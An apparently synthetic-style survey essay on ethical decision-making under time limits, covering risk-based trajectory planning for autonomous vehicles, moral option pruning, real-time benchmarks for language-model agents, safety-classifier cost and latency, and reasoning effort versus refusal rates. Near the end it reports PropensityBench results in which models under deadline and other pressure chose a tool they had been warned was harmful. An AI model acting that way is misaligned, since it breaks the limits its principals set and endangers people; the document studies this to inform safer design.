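Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, make ethical evaluation part of every planning cycle. Their car samples a set of trajectories, whose number depends on a grid the designers choose, and estimates the risk each one poses to every road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1.

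The harm estimate depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. If road users A and B have masses $m_A$ and $m_B$, and $u$ is their speed relative to each other just before they collide, the change for A is

$$u \times \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}$$

If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 m/s and the car's by 0.6 m/s. The model also includes the area of impact and whether the person is inside a vehicle. By design, it excludes age, gender and property damage.

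The car then sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity and considers only those in the highest level that contains any. One requirement for the top level is that the risk stays below a maximum acceptable value. This is a rule for single options. Within the chosen level, the car compares trajectories by a cost that includes

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

where each $w$ is a weight. $J_B$ is the average risk to everyone involved, and $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. $J_M$ depends on the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is. $J_R$ reduces the weight of risks to people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they have broken a traffic rule, but never to zero.

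The cost function also includes comfort and progress towards the destination, but only while the car has a fully valid trajectory. Otherwise, the car minimizes only the risk cost.

An invented example of a car behind a cyclist shows how the result depends on the sample. The figures are risks per 100,000 manoeuvres. The last column adds the average and the difference with equal weights and leaves out the other terms.

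| Trajectory | Risk to passenger | Risk to cyclist | Average | Difference | Risk cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake closely | 1 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Overtake widely, in the oncoming lane | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Stay behind | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

If nobody may face a risk above 4, only staying behind is acceptable. But if the sample contains only the two ways of overtaking, no trajectory meets the limit, and the car overtakes with the wider gap because that has the lower cost. This divides the risk fairly between the passenger and the cyclist, but exposes both to more than necessary. The designers could prevent this by always including a trajectory in the sample that slows the car down.

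Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, with the principles weighted equally. They compared it with a "selfish" planner, which considered only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Most risk values were close to zero, so they compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners both reduced risk for every group compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner produced much lower risks for pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish one, while the risk to its own car was similar or slightly higher. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced the highest risks, because collisions injure them more severely.

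The simulated accidents broadly confirmed this, although the total harm to people outside the car was similar with the ethical and selfish planners. This comparison is weak because there were few accidents. The tests also left out the responsibility term, because the other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. The tests varied how the car scored its trajectories but not how many it could examine, so they do not show how a shorter deadline would affect fairness.

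*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes a more recent planner that also estimates risk from the point of view of other road users. In tests, this risk generally differed from the risk estimated from the car's point of view, and reducing one could increase the other. The car drove more cautiously when others would find its actions hard to predict. If every point of view needed a full evaluation, a car with time to examine 50 trajectories from its own point of view could examine only ten from five points of view.

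### Which options people think of

People can't consider every option either, and morality seems to influence which ones come to mind. *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible* (Phillips and Cushman, 2017) reports three studies in which participants who had to answer quickly judged immoral acts impossible more often than those who had time to reflect. The effect was smaller for irrational acts. Watkins and Brandt (2019) replicated the effect for immoral acts in *The moral landscape of war*, a study whose design the journal had reviewed in advance.

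Other experiments have found little effect of time pressure on moral choices. In *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, about 1,500 people judged moral scenarios and statements either under a time limit of 10 or 35 seconds or after a delay, and their answers did not differ significantly. *Pulling the lever in a hurry* found no effect of an eight-second limit on choices in moral dilemmas, but it compared groups of only 25 and 28 people. These results are compatible with Phillips and Cushman's because the participants evaluated acts described to them. Time pressure could still affect which acts people think of on their own.

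### Excluding immoral options by default

Excluding immoral options early can save a lot of time. TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* explains that such options are rarely good solutions, so ignoring them is a useful shortcut. *How we know what not to think*, a review by Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), found that the actions people consider by default are usually both likely and valuable.

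Suppose a hospital robot has time to evaluate 20 options, and 80% of those it could generate break a moral rule. Only about four will be usable if it draws them at random, but all 20 will be if it excludes rule-breaking options from the start. If the options' values are normally distributed, this raises the expected value of its choice from about 1.03 to 1.87 standard deviations above the average.

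But an act that is usually wrong can be right in an emergency, such as breaking into a locked room to reach someone in a fire. If the robot needs an excluded option in one situation out of 10,000, excluding it is worthwhile on average only if the loss in that situation is less than about 8,400 standard deviations. If one standard deviation corresponds to five seconds of delay, this limit is just under 12 hours. A death is clearly worse than that delay, so the robot should not exclude the option permanently.

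The robot could instead exclude such options at first and reconsider them if it finds nothing acceptable, as Dennis's agent does. This keeps most of the saving in computing time in ordinary situations. The robot needs a limit on acceptable harm to recognize the emergency, and enough time left to evaluate the options it had excluded. Designers may still want to exclude some acts permanently, such as deliberately injuring a patient to finish a delivery.

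The exclusion of immoral options should also apply only to the agent's own actions. Phillips and Cushman suggest that people have a second way of thinking that lets them consider immoral behaviour by others. In Medical Xpress' *The impossibility of immorality* (2017), Phillips says it would be a terrible idea never to consider that something bad could happen to you. Similarly, a self-driving car that never considers running a red light still has to allow for other drivers doing so.

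### Whether an agent can be obliged to do what it had no time to find

Suppose an agent has time to evaluate only 20 options and chooses the least harmful of them, but the 21st would have saved a life. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent has failed in a duty. They have mostly discussed people, but the answer also affects what a designer should require of a machine.

One view is that the standard for judging a choice should not depend on the agent's limits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives the example of someone who freezes for a moment when a child falls off a pier. Helping immediately would have been better, even if stress made it impossible. On this view, limited agents should try to approach the ideal, and philosophers can study the ideal first, much as physicists first study motion without friction. Critics reply that physicists later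 add the friction, while many philosophers treat their ideal results as final.

Another view starts from the principle that "ought implies can". The philosopher Christopher Cherniak pointed out that checking 140 independent beliefs for consistency could involve about $10^{42}$ combinations of true and false, which would take an extremely fast computer 20 billion years. It seems odd to blame a person for not doing this.

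The dispute then depends on what "can" means. In 1997, Frances Howard-Snyder used the example of a novice playing chess against Anatoly Karpov, a former world champion. There may be a series of legal moves that would win, and the novice is physically able to make each one. She argued that the novice still cannot beat Karpov, because he does not know which moves to make, and so he cannot have a duty to win. Defenders of the objective standard can answer that the novice's ignorance excuses him but does not change which moves are best.

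Consequentialists often avoid part of this dispute by separating the standard for judging an act from the method for choosing one. Stenseke notes that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick did not intend their principle as a strict decision procedure. The 21st option could then be the right act even though the agent, using the right method, did not find it. Stenseke's "Moral Tractability Thesis" implies that a theory meant to guide an agent should set only problems the agent has the resources to solve. The thesis could also help to distinguish a lack of time or knowledge from moral failure.

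An agent's duties can't depend only on what it can compute before its deadline, though, because a manufacturer could then reduce a robot's duties by installing a slower processor, which would be absurd. The manufacturer, or whoever sets the robot's speed, also has a duty to give it enough time. In the earlier braking example, the car had 0.32 seconds to compute at 25 m/s and 1.33 seconds at 20 m/s. At 25 m/s, it may not be at fault for missing an option that takes a second to find, but someone may be at fault for letting it drive that fast where people often step into the road.

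This is the most useful standard for designers, because it covers both the choice and the time allowed for it. To apply it after an accident, investigators would need to know which options the agent had generated, which it had evaluated and when it had stopped. Vanderelst and Winfield point out that a separate ethical layer has access to all the data behind its decisions and could produce a report with this information.

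## Language-model agents under a clock

A language model writes its reasoning and its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For an agent built on such a model, the computing budget is mostly the number of tokens it can write before the deadline. At $r$ tokens per second, an agent with $T$ seconds can write

$$N = rT$$

tokens, including the ones that state its action. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, measured about 0.047 seconds per token for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, or 21 tokens per second. The car in the earlier braking example had 1.33 seconds at 20 m/s, in which one of these models could write 28 tokens, or about one sentence.

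Most tests of language models don't show the effects of limited computing time because the environment stays the same until the model answers. A mathematics problem doesn't change during ten minutes of reasoning, but a person an agent meets in a corridor will have walked away by then.

### Games that keep running

Wen and colleagues built the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, a set of three games that keep running while the model reasons. They measure time in tokens so that the results don't depend on server speed. The game advances one step each time the model has written a fixed number of tokens, set at 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000. If the model has not produced an action by then, the game applies a default action. The player keeps moving in the same direction in Snake and in Freeway, where the player crosses a road between moving cars. The player stands still in Overcooked, which involves making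 soup with a scripted partner.

The first comparison was between two kinds of agent, scored from 0 to 1. The fast agent uses DeepSeek V3, which answers without long reasoning, and chooses an action at every step. The planning agent uses DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and works out several actions in advance, even if the game moves on several steps while it does so. With 8,000 tokens per step, the fast agent's average score fell from 0.89 on easy tasks to 0.15 on hard ones. On tasks of medium difficulty, the planning agent's score fell from 0.92 with 32,000 tokens per step to 0.05 with 4,000.

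In one game of Snake, the fast agent went for the nearest food, which led to an unavoidable collision three steps later. The planning agent recognized the trap, but it was still reasoning about the position from two steps earlier, so the snake took the default action.

When the reasoning model, R1, was stopped at the end of its step and forced to answer, it scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for the fast agent, because a truncated answer usually contained no action. Useful actions came mainly when R1 finished reasoning within the budget. R1 therefore works more like a contract algorithm than an anytime algorithm.

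Wen and colleagues' AgileThinker gets some value from unfinished reasoning by running R1 and V3 at the same time. R1 reasons without interruption. Towards the end of each step, V3 reads the latest position and whatever R1 has written so far, then chooses an action. AgileThinker's score fell from 0.88 to 0.50 as the tasks got harder, and from 0.90 to 0.58 as the time per step got shorter.

V3 needs enough time to use R1's notes. With 8,000 tokens per step, AgileThinker did best when V3 had about 5,000 of them in Freeway and about 2,000 in the other two games. These amounts are close to the most V3 would normally use. AgileThinker did badly when V3 had only 500. Some of AgileThinker's advantage may come from extra computation, since two models write at once. If V3 has 2,000 tokens, the pair can write 25% more per step than R1 alone.

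AgileThinker's advantage also held in real time, with six minutes per step. It scored 0.88 to the fast agent's 0.24 in Freeway and 0.89 to 0.57 in Overcooked, but the gap was smaller in Snake, at 0.45 to 0.37. Six minutes per step is far too slow for a robot among people, and even the tightest setting in these tests, 4,000 tokens, corresponds to about three minutes.

### Newer models on faster clocks

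*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested more recent models on 100 small visual games, such as entering a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. Each game could run at normal speed, run more slowly, or pause until the model acted. The table gives the share of games that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won at two reasoning-effort settings.

| Speed of the game | Low reasoning effort | Very high reasoning effort |
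|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8% | 9% |
| 64 times slower | 42% | 57% |
| Paused | 58% | 75% |

More reasoning adds 17 percentage points when the game waits for the model but only one when it does not. At very high effort, Astra won 17% of games when they ran at a quarter of normal speed and 48% at a sixteenth. Slowing the game has much the same effect as speeding up the model, so a processor four times as fast would probably raise Astra's success rate only from 9% to 17%. One of the two researchers tried 20 of the games without having seen them before and won nine.

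A model can be slow because its servers are slow or because it writes too much. To separate these causes, *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used three clocks on 50 games and web tasks, such as bidding in an auction that is about to close. One runs in real time, one stops while the model computes, and one advances by a second for every 64 tokens the model writes. At high reasoning effort, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks with the clock that stops, 30% with the token clock and 14% in real time.

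Tang and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in six models. High effort helped all six with the clock stopped. On the token clock, the extra reasoning had a negative value of computation for Claude Opus 5, whose success rate fell from 44% to 30%, and a positive one for Kimi-K3, whose rate rose from 24% to 36%.

In one game of Gomoku, a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote that it had ten seconds per move but did not adjust its reasoning to fit. It checked the same coordinates again and again, generated 1,501 tokens and took 12.5 seconds.

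Reasoning for too long was the main cause of only 19% of the failures in real time. Another 13% came from acting when the model should have waited, or waiting when it should have acted. In a driving game, for example, Astra identified a gap in the road ahead and free pavement to its right, waited one second and crashed. Among models that respond quickly and have no setting for reasoning effort, such misjudgments caused 26% of failures. Jev, a model that answers in under a second, succeeded in all three attempts on only 8% of the tasks.

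People won 72% of the games, compared with 32% for the best model, but completed only 7% of the web tasks, compared with 52% for the best model. Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed more time to read and understand the rules of the web tasks. The same deadline may therefore be too short for a person to read a page of instructions but long enough for a language model to do so, while the reverse may be true of steering.

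### Slow reasoning before the game starts

AgileThinker runs its slow model during the game. An alternative is to do the slow reasoning beforehand and give the results to a fast model, much as ACAS X computes its table of advisories before the flight.

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The World Won't Wait* using RealtimeBench, their own set of 180 tasks in six types of game. Despite the name, it is not the benchmark that Tang and colleagues used. They compared Jev, which takes about half a second to choose from a list of actions, with GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that takes 19 seconds. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types when the games paused. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100, compared with 13.5 for Jev. None of the 13 models tested scored above 16.6, so speed alone was not enough here either.

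Their method, TORSI, uses GPT-6.1-sol between games to improve Jev's play:

1. Jev plays a set of practice tasks at normal speed.
2. GPT-6.1-sol studies the failures and tries other actions from saved positions, with the game paused or slowed.
3. It writes short instructions, such as releasing the jump button before jumping again, and Jev tries them at normal speed.
4. Jev keeps the new instructions for a type of game only if they raise its average score on a separate set of tasks.

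After two rounds, Jev's average score on tasks it had not practised rose from 13.5 to 24.2, and it improved in all six types of game. This cost about \$24 in computing, and Jev did not have to wait for the slower model during play. After a single round, the full method scored 19.4, but leaving out either GPT-6.1-sol's experiments or Jev's trial of the instructions brought the score back to between 13 and 14.

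The same instructions raised the average scores of three other models, although one of them got worse at two types of game. A score of 24 is still low, and Pan and colleagues did not test whether instructions from one game help in another. TORSI also needs an environment that it can save and restart, so a robot would have to practise in a simulator.

Written instructions can also slow an agent down by lengthening its prompt. According to *System-One RSI* (2026), compact models that decide in a single pass take 50–200 milliseconds, but long prompts or several images can multiply this time. The paper therefore favours changing the model's weights through practice, guided by a slower reasoning model, so that experience does not have to fit into the prompt.

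A capable model can also write a program to handle the part of a task that needs quick reactions. When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra run code, its success rate at normal speed rose from 9% to 31%. For the moving keyboard, it wrote a script that located the keys in the image and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. This works only if the model can describe in advance what the program should look for. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found that programs written by R1 helped in Freeway but did worse than direct play in Snake and Overcooked.

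Some robots run a slow planner alongside a fast controller. Pan and colleagues cite the examples of GR00T N1, a 2025 model for humanoid robots, and Hi Robot, a system for following open-ended instructions. Suppose a planner takes two seconds to decide what to pick up, and a controller adjusts the arm 50 times per second. If the planner has chosen a cup and someone moves it by 10 cm, the controller can follow it immediately. If someone replaces the cup with a knife just after the planner has observed the scene, nearly four seconds can pass before a decision reflects the change, because the planner has to finish its current decision and then make another. The controller therefore needs a few safety rules of its own.

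A designer who uses only one model can still choose its size to fit the time limit. *System1-Arena* (2026) cites earlier work in which matching a model's size and numerical precision to the time available improved results in a trading simulation and a fighting game.

### Training against a clock

All these designs use models that learned in environments that waited for them. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, on the games Snake and Frogger while the clock was running. Their clock was much faster than the Real-Time Reasoning Gym's, allowing 50 to 400 tokens per step in the tests. At DeepSeek's speed, 50 tokens take 2.4 seconds.

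The training method combines three techniques. First, the game keeps running during training, so the model loses reward if it reasons past an opportunity. Second, each new position enters the model's context as soon as it occurs, even in the middle of a line of reasoning, so the model can revise its decision before acting. Third, the model starts with an allowance of 1,600 tokens per step, which shrinks by about 20% after every 40 rounds of training to reach 50 tokens over 640 rounds.

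Schneider and colleagues added the techniques one at a time in Snake. The table shows the average reward, out of 1, on the kinds of task used in training and on a new kind, in which the snake had to eat numbered food in order.

| Training | Familiar tasks, 200 tokens | Familiar tasks, 50 tokens | New task, 200 tokens | New task, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
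| Game keeps running | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| New positions also arrive during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Game also speeds up gradually | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

Letting the game run during training makes the largest difference. New positions help mostly when the model has enough tokens left to use them. The gradual speed-up matters most on familiar tasks with little time, but adds only 0.03 on the new task with 50 tokens.

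When the time per step fell from 400 tokens to 50, the fully trained model lost 18% of its reward on familiar tasks and 31% on new ones, averaged over both games. A model trained to answer within a fixed token limit lost 43% and 54%, and one trained in games that waited for its move lost at least 97%. AgileThinker, running on the same small model, lost 60% and 52%, and its average reward on new tasks was 18% of the maximum. It did much worse than in its designers' tests, probably because the model was smaller and even the slowest clock allowed only a tenth as many tokens.

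The models also failed for different reasons. In a version of Frogger where the frog had to cross the road and return, each model was first limited to 50 tokens per step. The model trained on games that paused until it acted lost every game because something hit the frog before it moved. The model with a fixed limit always acted in time but made a fatal mistake in 76% of games. The fully trained model won 69% of games, lost 19% by acting too late, and lost 12% through mistakes. With 400 tokens per step, the model with a fixed limit won 97% of games and the fully trained model won 95%, so the more elaborate training is worthwhile mainly when time is short.

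These results come from one small model and two simple games, and a larger model might need less help or benefit more. The gradual speed-up also requires a trainer who can slow the environment down, which is easy in a simulator but impossible on a real road.

### Whether longer reasoning makes a model safer

A deadline may also leave a model less time to work out whether an action would do harm. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model combines information from different parts of a long text. The share of safe responses was 27% with low reasoning effort, 65% with medium and 80% with high. Going from medium to high more than doubled the length of the reasoning but improved safety less than going from low to medium.

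The paper mentions that the effort setting, besides changing the amount of computation, could affect the style of the answer and how readily the model applies its safety rules. An agent that ran out of tokens might therefore behave differently from one set to low effort.

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) cites one study that found reasoning models consistently safer with their reasoning switched off, and others that found reasoning improved safety. It suggests that differences in testing methods may explain the conflict. Extra reasoning seems most likely to improve safety when the model has to infer the harm, and it is not guaranteed to help in other cases.

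A model can also learn to reason longer only on difficult cases. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports that models trained this way wrote more when requests were ambiguous and achieved a better balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

*AdaGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to a separate model that judges whether text complies with a set of policies. The paper measures accuracy by the F1 score, which is high only if the judge misses few violations and raises few false alarms. On difficult cases, one small judge's score rose from 22 to 45 when it always reasoned. After it was trained to choose when to reason, it scored almost the same while reasoning on only 36% of checks. An earlier stage of training, on example verdicts, had made it stop reasoning altogether. A designer who trains a safety judge to be quick should therefore test it separately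 on difficult cases.

### What a safety classifier costs

Many systems use a separate classifier to check requests to a language model and the model's answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) learn from a written set of rules about what to block, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original version added 23% to the system's computation and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

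The original version checked requests and answers separately, so it could miss an answer that looked harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues replaced these checks with one classifier that reads both together. It was harder to defeat but took about 50% more computation. They then reduced the computation by putting a check that needs little of it before one that needs more, as in the earlier robot example. The table sets the single classifier's computation at 100.

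| Design | Relative computation |
|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and answer | 67 |
| One classifier for both together | 100 |
| Small classifier first, larger one for about 10% of traffic | 19 |
| Probe first, then a probe and a classifier together | 2.5 |

Part of the drop to 19 comes from a more efficient large classifier, which on its own cut computation by a factor of three. In the two-stage design, the small classifier accounts for 77% of the remaining computation because it checks everything, so making the first stage more efficient saves the most. The final version uses a linear probe, a simple formula that detects signs of harmful content in the numbers the language model has already computed while writing. The probe adds almost no computation, and the whole system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If the single classifier added about 35% (1.5 times 23%) to the original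 computation, the final version would add roughly 1%.

Work at other laboratories supports this design. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes earlier systems in which a probe passed some cases to a language model. These systems kept most of the language model's accuracy while using little more computation than the probe alone. The monitor in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) computes more terms of its formula only when its result is uncertain, and it achieves similar accuracy to the full formula with a fraction of the computation.

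A check that takes less computation can still add more delay, depending on when it runs. A classifier can check an answer while the model is still writing it, as Anthropic's does, and add little delay, but an agent that is about to press a button or move an arm has to wait for the check to finish. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore counts the increase in response time as a separate disadvantage when it compares combinations of defences.

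How much this delay matters depends on how fast the agent is. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), a staged filter for toxic text took 59 milliseconds with one setting and 75 with another that sent more cases to its last stage. An extra 75 milliseconds makes no practical difference to GPT-6.1-sol's 19 seconds, but it would more than double the response time of a compact model that decides in 50 milliseconds.

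Staged checks also make the delay uneven. Suppose a filter takes 20 milliseconds to check each action and another 300 for the tenth of actions it finds suspicious, so that it adds 50 milliseconds on average. In one of Pan and colleagues' games of Snake, the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. Jev takes about 520 milliseconds on average, so most actions would pass the filter after about 540, in time for the next move. The suspicious ones would take about 840 and arrive too late. The system would then apply its default action in the cases where the filter had detected a possible danger. Whether that is safe depends on what the default does, as with the robots and cars in the section on fallbacks.

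### Being told that time is short

A message about a deadline can change a model's behaviour even if it doesn't reduce the model's computing time. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models simulated tasks with two tools that would achieve the same result. The instructions warned against one tool and explained the harm it would do, while the permitted tool kept returning errors. The researchers then put the models under increasing levels of six kinds of pressure, including time limits, a lack of resources and the prospect of more autonomy.

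All six kinds of pressure made models more likely to choose the harmful tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score of the highlighted models, at 79% under pressure. This figure combines different kinds of pressure, so it does not show the effect of a time limit alone. The tool's name also made a large difference. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful tool 16% of the time when the tool's name suggested harm and 59% when the name sounded harmless, although the warning was the same. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may resist pressure better or worse.

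PropensityBench only tells the model that it has a deadline, whereas the token clocks in the games limit its computation regardless of what it is told. A faster processor helps a model that runs out of tokens before it has considered the harm, but not one that has enough time and breaks a rule because someone has told it to hurry. That model needs different training or a separate check that it cannot skip.

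A test could separate the effects of a stated deadline and a short token limit by running agents with and without the deadline, under both a long and a short limit. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (Balaji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes setting the limit by training models to keep their reasoning to a given length. This avoids cutting the reasoning off in the middle, which usually produced no action in the Real-Time Reasoning Gym and would provide little evidence about safety.

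Tang and colleagues want models to pay more attention to the time available, but PropensityBench suggests that attention to a deadline can make them less careful. A designer could give the deadline only to the program that sets the token limits and withhold it from the model that checks for harm. This might not be enough, because a model can often infer from the situation that time is short, such as when a patient is calling for help.
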